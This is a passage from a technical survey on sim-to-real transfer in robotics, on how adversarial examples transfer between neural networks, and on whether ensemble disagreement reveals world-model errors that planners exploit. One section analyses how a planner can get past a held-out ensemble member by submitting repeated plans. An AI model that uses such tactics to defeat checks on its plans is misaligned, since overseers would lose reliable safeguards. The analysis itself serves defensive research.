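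$$\mathbb E_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[\, \mathbb E_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\left[ \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) \right] \right] .$$

Here $\tau$ is one rollout of the policy in the simulator with parameters $\mu$. These parameters included the mass of each part of the arm, which varied from a quarter to four times its default, and the friction of the puck, which varied from 0.1 to 5. The time between actions also varied, and the policy received noisy sensor readings.

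The policy doesn't receive the parameter values, but it has a memory of earlier states and actions, so it can adapt if the puck slides further than usual. It succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials on the real arm, against 91 per cent in simulation. Two policies without memory give a cleaner test of randomization. The one trained with randomization succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials, and the one trained without it failed in all 10. The choice of which parameters to randomize also mattered. When Peng and colleagues kept the puck's friction fixed during training, the success rate of the policy with memory fell to 48 per cent on the real arm.

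Like the score in PETS, this objective is an average with no penalty for disagreement, so a rare setting has little influence on the policy unless failure there loses a very large amount of reward.

### Parameter errors and structural errors

Suppose an engineer doesn't know how well a car brakes on a wet road, so she draws a constant deceleration between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² for each copy of her simulator. From 20 m/s, the copies stop in 36.4 to 44.4 metres. If the real deceleration is a constant 4.7 m/s², only a parameter is uncertain, and the range covers the true stopping distance of 42.6 metres. But the real tyres in the earlier example slow the car at an average of 5 m/s² from 10 m/s and only 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, where it needs 50 metres to stop. The simulator then has a structural error, because no constant deceleration fits both speeds.

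She could extend the range down to 3.5 m/s², so that some copies need 57 metres to stop. A policy that left enough room for those copies would be safe. But a policy with memory may lose this protection. Once it has measured 5 m/s² in a stop from 10 m/s, the only copies that match that measurement all stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres, which is 10 metres less than the real stopping distance.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, put the distinction in mathematical form. They show that changing a simulator's parameters to $p$ has the same effect as keeping the standard parameters and adding an extra torque $\tau_{\mathrm{DR}}(s; p)$ at the robot's joints, which depends on the state $s$. If $\mathcal P$ contains all the parameter settings the simulator allows, randomization can produce only the torque functions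 in the set

$$\mathcal F = \{\, \tau_{\mathrm{DR}}(\cdot\,; p) : p \in \mathcal P \,\} .$$

The difference between the real robot and the standard simulator is also a torque function, and Cha and colleagues state that transfer requires it to belong to $\mathcal F$. This requirement is too strict, since a policy can tolerate a small difference that no copy reproduces exactly. But it does define structural error as a difference outside $\mathcal F$.

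Cha and colleagues tested the consequences on a humanoid robot weighing about 100 kilograms. In a simulator not used for training, policies trained with ordinary randomization walked at 0.42 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s. When they added springs to the joints, which no training copy contained, two of the three policies collapsed and the third made no progress. On the real robot, the randomized policies walked well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but all of them fell on a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick.

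Policies from a rival method, which generates the extra torques with random neural networks, walked at 0.36 m/s with the springs and crossed the mat, so both tasks were possible. But the springs may not explain the whole failure, because the randomized policies had reached only about half the commanded speed even without them.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists simulator errors other than wrong parameter values, including robot parts that bend although the simulator treats them as rigid, errors from calculating continuous motion in discrete steps, and the effects of heat and wear. Another error comes from batteries, because a drop in voltage lowers a motor's maximum torque and few simulators model this. An engineer who knows about the effect can add it to the equations with an unknown coefficient and randomize the coefficient. If she doesn't know about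 it, she can only randomize the parameters already in the simulator, and no range of values for those will include the effect.

### A stopping test that stays inside the simulator

A policy can also overfit the particular copies it trained on. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the *simulation optimization bias*. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected return of a policy with weights $\theta$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. Training on $n$ sampled simulators maximises the average $\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_i J(\theta, \xi_i)$, although the goal is a high average over the whole distribution. The bias is

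$$b = \mathbb E\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb E_\xi\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \ge 0 .$$

Suppose half of all roads are dry, where a car needs 25 metres to stop, and half are wet, where it needs 50. Braking late scores 10 on a dry road and −20 on a wet one, an average of −5. Braking early always scores 6, the best possible average. If training uses a single random road, the best score is 10 when the road is dry and 6 when it is wet. The expected best score is therefore 8, which is 2 above the best possible average, so the bias is 2. With five random roads, braking late looks better only if all five are dry, a 1 in 32 chance, and the bias falls to 0.125.

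The bias is hard to compute, so Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the *optimality gap*, which is the difference between a policy's average return and the best possible one. Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses it to decide when to stop training:

1. It draws a set of simulators and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It draws several new sets from the same distribution and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
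3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in that reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and records how much more the reference earns.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the average difference. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise the algorithm starts again with more simulators.

Every simulator in this comparison has the same equations. The engineer's copies have decelerations between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s². If crossing the line carries a very large penalty, the candidate and every reference policy learn to brake about 44.4 metres before it. The difference between them is close to zero, so the candidate passes. The real car needs 50 metres to stop, so it crosses the line at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

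Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the randomized simulators cover the target, which nobody can guarantee for a real system. They tried their policies on two laboratory devices, a tilting plate for centring a ball (40 trials per policy) and a cart for balancing a pole (10 trials per policy). Policies from randomized simulators transferred in most cases, while those from a single standard simulator succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. For every method, the gap between simulation and reality was larger on the cart. Muratore and colleagues suspect this was due to effects missing from the model, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

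### Training in several physics engines

Randomizing the parameters of one engine leaves its contact solver and integration method unchanged. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a single humanoid controller in up to three engines at once (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis) and kept MuJoCo for testing. The controller had to imitate 14 motions, and an attempt failed if the average error in body position ever exceeded half a metre.

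The controller succeeded in 3.6 per cent of MuJoCo attempts after training in IsaacSim alone, and in 56.4 per cent after training in all three engines. Lei and colleagues emphasise this gain of 52.8 percentage points, but IsaacSim was the weakest baseline. Training in IsaacGym alone gave 50 per cent, so the gain over the best single engine was 6.4 points. Adding an engine did not always help, since training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave 10 per cent, less than the 12.1 per cent from Genesis alone. The best evidence that several engines can do more than parameter randomization comes from a test on one motion, where controllers trained in a single engine with randomized parameters succeeded in 10 per cent of MuJoCo attempts and the three-engine controller succeeded in all of them.

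Lei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They picture the real dynamics $T_0$ and the dynamics $T_i$ of each engine as points in a space. A mixture $Q = \sum_i w_i T_i$ uses engine $i$ with probability $w_i$ at each step, and all possible mixtures together form the engines' *convex hull*, which for three points is the triangle between them. They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, the average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into another. The distance $\Delta_i$ between engine $i$ and reality is its value for the state and action where it is largest, and $\varepsilon_{\text{hull}}$ is the corresponding distance for the best mixture. The return of any policy under the best mixture then differs from its real return by at most

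$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_V\, \varepsilon_{\text{hull}} ,$$

where $L_V$ limits how fast a policy's value changes with the state. The same formula with $\Delta_i$ holds for a single engine.

To conclude that the mixture is better, Lei and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon_{\text{hull}}$ is strictly smaller than every $\Delta_i$. It can't be larger, because the hull contains each engine. Whether it is smaller depends on the engines' errors, which the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem also applies only to the best weights, which nobody can find without knowing the real dynamics. An equal mixture may be further from reality than the best engine.

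The picture of points and triangles also makes the assumption look safer than it is. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, and two engines predict 38 and 42. The average of their predictions is right, but an equal mixture of the engines stops the car at 38 metres half the time and at 42 the other half, so its Wasserstein distance from the true outcome is 2 metres, the same as for either engine. Whenever the real outcome is certain, the mixture's distance in a given situation is the weighted average of the engines' distances. Mixing then helps only if the engines have their largest errors in different situations. If one engine is 4 metres off in the wet and exact in the dry, and another is the reverse, an equal mixture is 2 metres off in both.

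An error that all the engines share sets a minimum for $\varepsilon_{\text{hull}}$. If every engine predicts a stopping distance of 40 metres in the wet and the true distance is 50, every mixture is also 10 metres off. Adding engines with the same friction law doesn't lower this minimum, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound multiplies this minimum by $99\,L_V$.

Testing on a held-out engine can't measure this floor. The MuJoCo test can reveal an error only where MuJoCo differs from the training engines, and all of them assume rigid bodies and Coulomb friction. If MuJoCo also predicts a stopping distance of 40 metres when the real distance is longer, a policy that brakes 40 metres before the line will pass the test but overshoot the line on the road.

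Lei and colleagues tested their controllers on a real humanoid, a Unitree G1, and report success "in all cases", but they don't say how many trials they ran. They had also trained these controllers with parameter randomization and didn't include a single-engine controller for comparison, so the test doesn't show what the additional engines contributed.

### Robust policies and real data

Many policies trained in simulation have worked on real robots, even though every simulator has structural errors. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions in races. They point out that a simulator doesn't have to match reality exactly if the policy is robust to the difference. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the underside of their puck, which reduced its friction and changed its contact with the table, and the robot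 arm pushing it still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials. If the puck goes off course, the policy can detect this and push again. A structural error does more harm when a car brakes at the last moment, because the car can't try again.

Widening the parameter ranges does not always help. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, found that wide ranges can include tasks with no solution, such as a peg too large for its hole. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it learned only to reach the handle. There is also a theoretical reason to limit the ranges. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the loss from uniform randomization that grows as $N^3 \log N$ with the number $N$ of candidate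 simulators, so going from 10 candidates to 20 raises the bound about tenfold.

Chebotar and colleagues instead start with a moderate range and adjust it with real data. Their method, SimOpt, trains a policy on the current distribution $p_\phi$ and runs it three times on the real robot. It then runs the same policy in thousands of simulators and changes $\phi$ to reduce

$$\mathbb E_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[ D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}}) \right] ,$$

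where $D$ measures how far a simulated trajectory is from the real one. A limit on each change keeps the new distribution close to the old one, and the cycle repeats. After two rounds, a robot could swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole in 90 per cent of 20 trials. Another opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round.

These rollouts come from the policy, so they test the simulator in the situations the policy leads to. This makes a large difference for the car on the wet road. If the engineer fits a constant deceleration to a stop from 20 m/s as well as her original stop from 10 m/s, the least-squares estimate falls from 5 to 4.05 m/s². The simulator then predicts a stopping distance of 49.4 metres from 20 m/s, close to the true 50, but its prediction from 10 m/s is 2.4 metres too long. No constant deceleration fits both stops, which is a sign of structural error.

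A close fit doesn't prove that the parameters are right. In the peg experiment, Chebotar and colleagues noticed that more damping in the robot's joints could compensate for too much compliance, so different settings could produce similar motion. Those settings may give different results in a new situation. Adjusting the distribution can also narrow it around a wrong value, as happens to a Bayesian posterior when the model class is wrong.

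When the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, Aljalbout and colleagues suggest training a network on real data to correct its output, as one group did for the aerodynamic forces on a fast drone. *World Translation* (2026) points out that such corrections usually depend on another assumption, that the robot can work out unobserved factors from its past observations. A car that has not yet braked on a wet road may have no observations that show how much grip its tyres have lost.

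## What does the transfer of adversarial inputs between models show about shared errors?

Researchers have studied image classifiers far more thoroughly than world models to learn whether a search against one model finds errors that other models share. An adversarial input is one that a program has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network label a series of photographs as ostriches by altering them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. An adversarial input built against one model transfers if it also makes a separately trained model err. Searching for adversarial inputs resembles planning, since both look for inputs that produce a desired output.

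### Measuring transfer

Szegedy and colleagues describe the search as an optimization problem. Let $x$ be an image whose $m$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest alteration $r$ that produces this label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

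This is a targeted attack. A non-targeted attack accepts any wrong label.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts an image only if both models classify the original correctly and the altered version fools the model it was built for. The transfer rate is the share of these images that also fool the other model. Requiring both models to classify the original correctly keeps the second model's ordinary mistakes from counting as transfer.

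A fair measurement also needs a comparison with random noise of the same size, because enough distortion of any kind will make a classifier err. It should count how often both models make the same wrong prediction. An attack that makes two networks misclassify an image of a fish has transferred even if their wrong labels differ, but a disagreement penalty can apply only when they do differ, such as when one network classifies the fish as an orange and the other as a balloon.

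### Networks trained on separate data

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on a common training set. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half. They trained a third network, with the same design as the smaller of the two, on the second half. Then they altered test images until the smaller network trained on the first half misclassified all of them.

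The network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9 per cent of these images, compared with 2.4 per cent of images with random noise of about the same size. When Szegedy and colleagues made the alterations about 1.6 times as large, the network misclassified 43 per cent of the altered images, but still only 2.7 per cent of images with noise of that size. The two networks shared no training images, so the errors can't come from chance peculiarities of one sample. Training an ensemble's members on separate logs from the same source would not remove these errors.

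Sharing the data increased transfer. The larger network from the same half misclassified 26 per cent of the images with the original alterations and 98 per cent with larger alterations. In the other direction, small alterations built against the larger network fooled the smaller one on only about 6 per cent of the images, hardly more often than they fooled the network from the other half.

### Attacks built on several networks at once

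*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three sizes of ResNet. It used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. After a non-targeted attack on one network, each of the others misclassified between 61 and 95 per cent of the altered photographs. With noise of about the same size, they misclassified only 14 to 33 per cent. The alterations were fairly large, averaging about 23 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Alterations of 1.2 to 1.6 were enough to make the attacked network misclassify photographs, but no more than 16 per cent of them transferred to any other network.

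Liu and colleagues also counted how often two networks made the same mistake. When both misclassified a photograph altered to fool VGG-16, they chose the same wrong label in 13 to 40 per cent of cases. That is a high rate with 999 wrong labels available, although chance would produce more than one match in 999, because networks confuse some categories much more often than others. In the other 60 to 87 per cent of joint errors, the networks disagreed, which would have been a warning.

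A planner wants a particular prediction, such as a car that stops before the line, so targeted attacks are the closer comparison. When Liu and colleagues built a targeted attack on one network, the others gave the target label for at most 4 per cent of the photographs. They then attacked four networks at once and kept the fifth out of the search. With equal weights, the attack looks for an image $x^*$ that minimises

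$$-\log\left( \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(t \mid x^*) \right),$$

where $p_i(t \mid x^*)$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target label $t$. The fifth network now gave the target label for 11 to 46 per cent of the photographs, depending on which network it was. These alterations were larger, at about 30, but attacks of that size on a single network still transferred their label in no more than 5 per cent of cases. Random noise never produced the target label.

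The attack's success depended on how closely the fifth network resembled the four attacked networks. When the fifth network was a ResNet, two of the other four were also ResNets, and it gave the target label for 38 to 46 per cent of the photographs. VGG-16 did so for 24 per cent and GoogLeNet for 11 per cent. A planner that scores plans by the average of several members searches in a similar way to this attack. An input that exploits a quirk of one member raises the average only slightly, so the search favours inputs that fool several members, and these are more likely to fool another one.

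In one respect, the comparison overstates how hard it is to fool a world model. A targeted attack on these networks has to produce one particular label out of 1,000, but a braking plan goes wrong whenever every member predicts a short enough stopping distance, even if the predicted distances differ.

### The size of the shared region

If shared errors were isolated points among all possible images, a search would rarely find one by accident. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated how many independent directions lead from an image to an error. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's loss, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. Suppose a step of fixed size fools the network if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of an equal step along $g$. A set of $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $r_i$ then leads to errors if

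$$g \cdot r_i \ge \alpha \|g\| \quad \text{for every } i .$$

The squares of the projections $g \cdot r_i$ sum to at most $\|g\|^2$, so $k\alpha^2 \le 1$, or $k \le 1/\alpha^2$. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, there can be at most 25 such directions. This calculation treats the loss as linear, so Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting images on the networks themselves.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports tests on two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. Altering an image in any of 44 perpendicular directions, on average, fooled the first network, and about 25 of these directions also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network in 99 per cent of cases and the second in 89 per cent, so a search that reaches one of these combinations will usually find an error that both networks make. For two convolutional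 networks, the usual type for images, only about 15 directions fooled the first network, and about 2 of these also fooled the second. The alterations in both tests were about three times as large per pixel as those Szegedy and colleagues used.

### Explanations for transfer

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial inputs to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, and argued that this also explains why the inputs transfer. If networks for the same task learned similar linear functions, the same alteration would mislead all of them. Liu and colleagues found evidence against this explanation for their larger networks, whose gradients on the same photograph were nearly perpendicular to one another.

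They proposed instead that the networks have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where a network's label changes. In a two-dimensional slice through that space, the boundaries around the correct label matched well across all five networks. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the boundaries of two digit classifiers were. On average, the first classifier changed its label after a step of 1.64 in the adversarial direction, and the second's boundary was only 0.32 from that point. A typical attack used a step of 5, which takes the image well past both boundaries. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of a real image of another digit.

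Similar boundaries explain how an attack transfers, but they leave open why separately trained networks draw them in the same places. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the networks learn the same patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as a function $\phi$ that assigns a number to each image. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb E[y\,\phi(x)] > 0$. It is also *non-robust* if small alterations $\delta$, chosen separately for each image, can reverse this correlation:

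$$\mathbb E\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\,\phi(x + \delta)\right] < 0 .$$

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They altered a picture of a dog slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". They did this for a collection of small photographs in ten classes and trained a new network on the result. On ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, the new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The new network could only have learned to classify ordinary photographs from patterns in the alterations, so the first network must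 have relied on patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the harder set. Adversarial images from the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from this set. One would expect this if transfer comes from common features, though five designs are a small sample.

Two later papers dispute what kind of features these are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, so they may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are useful only to networks trained in the same way. For example, features from networks that learned from labels were of little use to networks that learned by comparing images, and adversarial inputs hardly transferred between the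 two. This weakens the claim that the features are a property of the data alone, since the training objective also affects which ones a network learns.

World models can learn features of this kind too. Suppose the logs record whether a car's wipers were on but not whether the road was wet, and drivers used the wipers whenever the road was wet and never when it was dry. Every member learns that a hard stop from 20 m/s takes 50 metres with the wipers on and 25 metres with them off. This is correct for every logged trip, and a member trained on other drivers' logs would learn the same rule. But a planner that controls the wipers can switch them off on a wet road and brake from 20 m/s only 25 metres before a stop line. Every member predicts that the car will stop in time, but it crosses the line at 14 m/s.

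### Attacks on internal representations

Adversarial inputs may also transfer because networks represent images in similar ways inside their layers. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) supports this explanation with attacks built on networks that had some training against small alterations. These attacks changed many of the internal features of other networks, and they were better than attacks built on ordinary networks at making other networks predict the attacker's chosen label.

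Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that transfer doesn't require matching representations. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ internal values. A second network uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ as its internal values and $Q^\top w$ as its weights, for some invertible matrix $Q$. Its output is

$$(Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x),$$

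so the two networks give the same answer to every input, and an attack on the input harms both equally. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal values, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. When $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of these two changes has mean zero and variance $1/H$. With 512 internal values, its standard deviation is about 0.04, so almost none of the effect transfers.

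Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten copies of a ResNet that differed only in their random seed. Alterations to the images worked about as well on the other copies as on the attacked ones. Alterations to the internal values transferred much less, though somewhat better in the first layer. Attacking more networks at once made no clear difference to transfer, unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The copies may already have been so similar that attacking one was enough.

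A planner searches over actions, which are inputs to every member, so its exploits resemble attacks on the image, the kind that transfers between models. Searching directly over one model's latent states would be more likely to find errors peculiar to that model. Even against such a search, an ensemble offers less protection if its members share an encoder, because they start from the same internal values.

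### Why low transfer can mislead

Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which adversarial inputs don't transfer between two vulnerable models. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98 per cent accurate, and over 60 per cent of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of each image so that the pixels' values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The quadratic model can multiply the two values to identify the digit, but the linear model can't, so it doesn't use those pixels.

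Both models could still be fooled, but by different changes. Flipping the signs of both centre pixels leaves their product unchanged, whereas flipping only one changes the apparent digit for the quadratic model and has no effect on the linear one. To fool both models, an attacker had to combine an attack on each. So failure to transfer can protect a member that the attacker's search doesn't use, but it protects an ensemble less if the search can attack the ensemble as a whole.

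According to *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer depends on the pair of models and the attack method. One method transferred best between detectors with the same underlying network, and another between detectors with the same pretraining or training data. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the two models are a poor match, and the target could still be easy to fool in another way. Training against attacks can also make models more alike, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found for image classifiers.

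### Attacks on world models

Most transfer tests on world models alter what the model observes. *ARB4WM* (2026) altered the camera images of one agent from the Dreamer family and showed the same images to other agents on a simulated reaching task. It measured performance loss as the shortfall from the highest possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an imperfect agent shows some loss even without an attack. The loss averaged about 0.76 with images from the most effective source agent and about 0.55 with images from standard Dreamer. *BadWAM* (2026) tested variants of a model that predicts both future images and a robot's actions. Attacks built for one variant were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker on a second variant than attacks built for the second.

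Finding the same weakness in several models does not show that an adversarial input made for one would work on another. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) attacked four world models separately and distorted the perceived state in all of them. An attack on the predicted dynamics worked on only three, because the fourth model's dynamics predictor doesn't receive the observation directly. Changing a model's design can therefore remove a weakness that separate training runs of the same design would share.

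These attacks give the model a false observation, whereas a planner gives it a true observation and an action sequence whose outcome the model mispredicts. A small alteration to a photograph also leaves the correct label unchanged, so researchers know at once that the new prediction is wrong. Changing a plan changes what really happens, so researchers have to execute the plan to find out whether the prediction was wrong.

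A search over plans can also move further from the data than an attack on an image, which stays close to a real photograph. Liu and colleagues found that their five networks had similar boundaries near the photograph. Much further away, the networks gave different labels, and even the three ResNets disagreed. If world models behave in the same way, disagreement should reveal errors better on extreme plans than on plans that differ only a little from the logs. This can't be a general rule, though, because networks that extrapolate linearly in the same way can also agree far from their data.

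Few published studies appear to have tested whether plans that exploit one dynamics model's errors also exploit another's. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues came close in their comparison of image-based world models. They found that versions of a model trained with different random seeds made strongly correlated errors on the candidate plans that the planner rated best.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, provide indirect evidence. They studied a released world model, DINO-WM, on a task where an agent must reach a goal through a door in a wall. The planner, like that of PETS, samples action sequences in rounds, with 300 sequences per round. Its success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, although the model's predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. The agent moved two units per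 unit of action in the images but only one unit in the recorded positions, so the model predicted that an action would move the agent only half as far as it did.

A predictor retrained on the same records would learn the same mistake. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among the released predictor and four retrained ones, success rose from 39 to 61 per cent. Correcting the position records and fine-tuning the model raised it to 82 per cent. The penalty therefore achieved about half the gain that correction and fine-tuning did, which is consistent with a mixture of individual and shared errors. But a poorly tuned penalty could also explain the difference, and the experiment did not test whether a predictor outside the search would rate the failed plans highly.

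### Approval by a held-out member

One safeguard is to keep one member out of the search and use it to check the final plan. If the planner exploited an error found only in the other members, the held-out member will probably predict a worse result, which is a reason to reject the plan. If it also predicts a good result, the plan may be good, or it may rely on an error that the held-out member shares.

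The held-out fifth member's prediction doesn't show whether the plan will work. Suppose the car's wipers are on, and the planner switches them off and brakes 25 metres before the line. If the road is dry and the driver had left the wipers on by accident, the plan works. If the road is wet, the car overshoots. The fifth member receives the same speed, brake pressure and wiper setting in both cases, so it makes the same prediction and the plan passes the check both times.

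The check can still remove many bad plans. Suppose that, of 100 plans optimized against four members, 60 are good, 30 exploit errors that the fifth member mostly doesn't share, and 10 exploit errors common to all five. The fifth member approves 57 of the good plans, 3 of the 30 and all of the last 10. The share of bad plans falls from 40 per cent of the original 100 to 19 per cent of the 70 approved. But the ratio of good plans to plans that exploit shared errors hardly changes, falling from 6:1 to 5.7:1.

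Adding more held-out members of the same kind doesn't filter out plans that exploit an error they all share. If two members must both approve a plan, and their individual errors are independent, about 16 per cent of the approved plans are bad. With ten members, the share rises to 22 per cent, because each member wrongly rejects a few good plans but none rejects the plans that exploit a shared error.

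The check also becomes weaker if the planner can keep trying, because the search then includes finding a plan that the held-out member approves. Suppose the held-out member approves one in ten plans that exploit only the other members' errors. If the planner submits ten such plans with independent chances of approval, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

To measure how often a held-out member approves bad plans, an engineer has to execute a sample of plans, including some that the member rejected, and calculate the fraction of failed plans that it had approved. This fraction is the transfer rate for exploited plans. It is specific to that planner and those members, so a stronger search or a different set of members could change it.

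## How well does disagreement track error where a planner goes?

Researchers who can run the true system can compare disagreement with the true error directly. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if disagreement and error rank the predictions in the same order and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states a common view in offline reinforcement learning, that errors outside the log's coverage are typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. The measured correlations vary widely depending on which states and actions the researchers include.

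### Replaying imagined steps in the true simulator

Lu and colleagues measured the correlation between disagreement and error on two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. In the simpler of two tests, they trained ensembles on one log and calculated the errors on logs that different policies had produced with the same robot.

The second test used the steps that planning itself produces:

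1. They trained policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations without any penalty.
2. They compared each policy's return in the model with its real return, and kept the five policies that the model overrated most.
3. They ran these policies in the model and recorded the uncertainty at every imagined step.
4. They loaded each imagined state into MuJoCo, which served as the true environment, applied the same action and recorded the next state.

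The squared difference between that state and the model's prediction is the error of the single step. Earlier errors in the rollout don't add to it, because MuJoCo starts each step from the imagined state. The rank correlations with this error were:

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
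| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The ensemble standard deviation here, $\sigma_*$, includes the noise that the members predict. The largest pairwise difference measures only disagreement, and it follows the same pattern. On HalfCheetah, all three measures tracked error much less well on steps taken by policies that exploit the model, and Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties need to detect such errors better. On Hopper, there was almost no change. Two robots are too few to show which result is typical.

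Lu and colleagues still judge the penalties favourably and say that some capture the model's errors surprisingly well. With the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, longer rollouts and the same settings for every dataset, they reached an average score of 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO. On the dataset where MOPO had scored 23.7, they reached 105.8 with MOPO's own penalty. For that result they used 12 models, rollouts of 43 steps and a penalty weight of about 39, while MOPO's weight had been at most 5. Poor settings therefore explain much of MOPO's low score on that dataset. But they appear to have found the better settings through test runs in the environment, which an engineer with only a log can't make.

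The exploiting policies had trained without a disagreement penalty, so they went wherever the model overestimated the reward. A planner with that penalty would avoid many of those steps, and a larger share of the errors it still met would probably be ones with little disagreement. The correlations in the table don't cover such a planner.

### Close to a trained policy and far from it

Vakalis tested five predictors on one frozen image encoder. The correlation between their disagreement and their error fell from 0.68 near a trained policy's behaviour to 0.03 under random actions (95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.08). In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situations and the later actions separately, in four steps each, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour.

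This matters for a planner that samples action sequences, because its first candidates may look more like random actions than like a trained policy's. But a low correlation within one group doesn't prove that disagreement is useless there. If every random action produced high disagreement, a penalty would still steer the planner away from all of them, even though it wouldn't separate the worst actions from the less bad ones.

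One possible remedy is to add a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. Vakalis averaged the disagreement, expressed as a percentile, with such a distance score. For the five predictors, this raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to three separately trained runs of each of two other world models. TD-MPC2 learns from task rewards, while LeWorldModel learns only to predict video. The rank correlations with error were:

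| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The distance term made the ranking slightly worse for both models. Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and retesting any distance term on each new kind of model. All these tests used one running robot and one way of combining the scores, so another way might do better.

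An example from Lu and colleagues suggests why distance from the training data adds so little. In one imagined Hopper rollout, some steps closely resembled the training data but had badly wrong predictions, while others were far from the data and had accurate ones. A distance score would rank the accurate predictions as less reliable than the wrong ones.

### Shifted images

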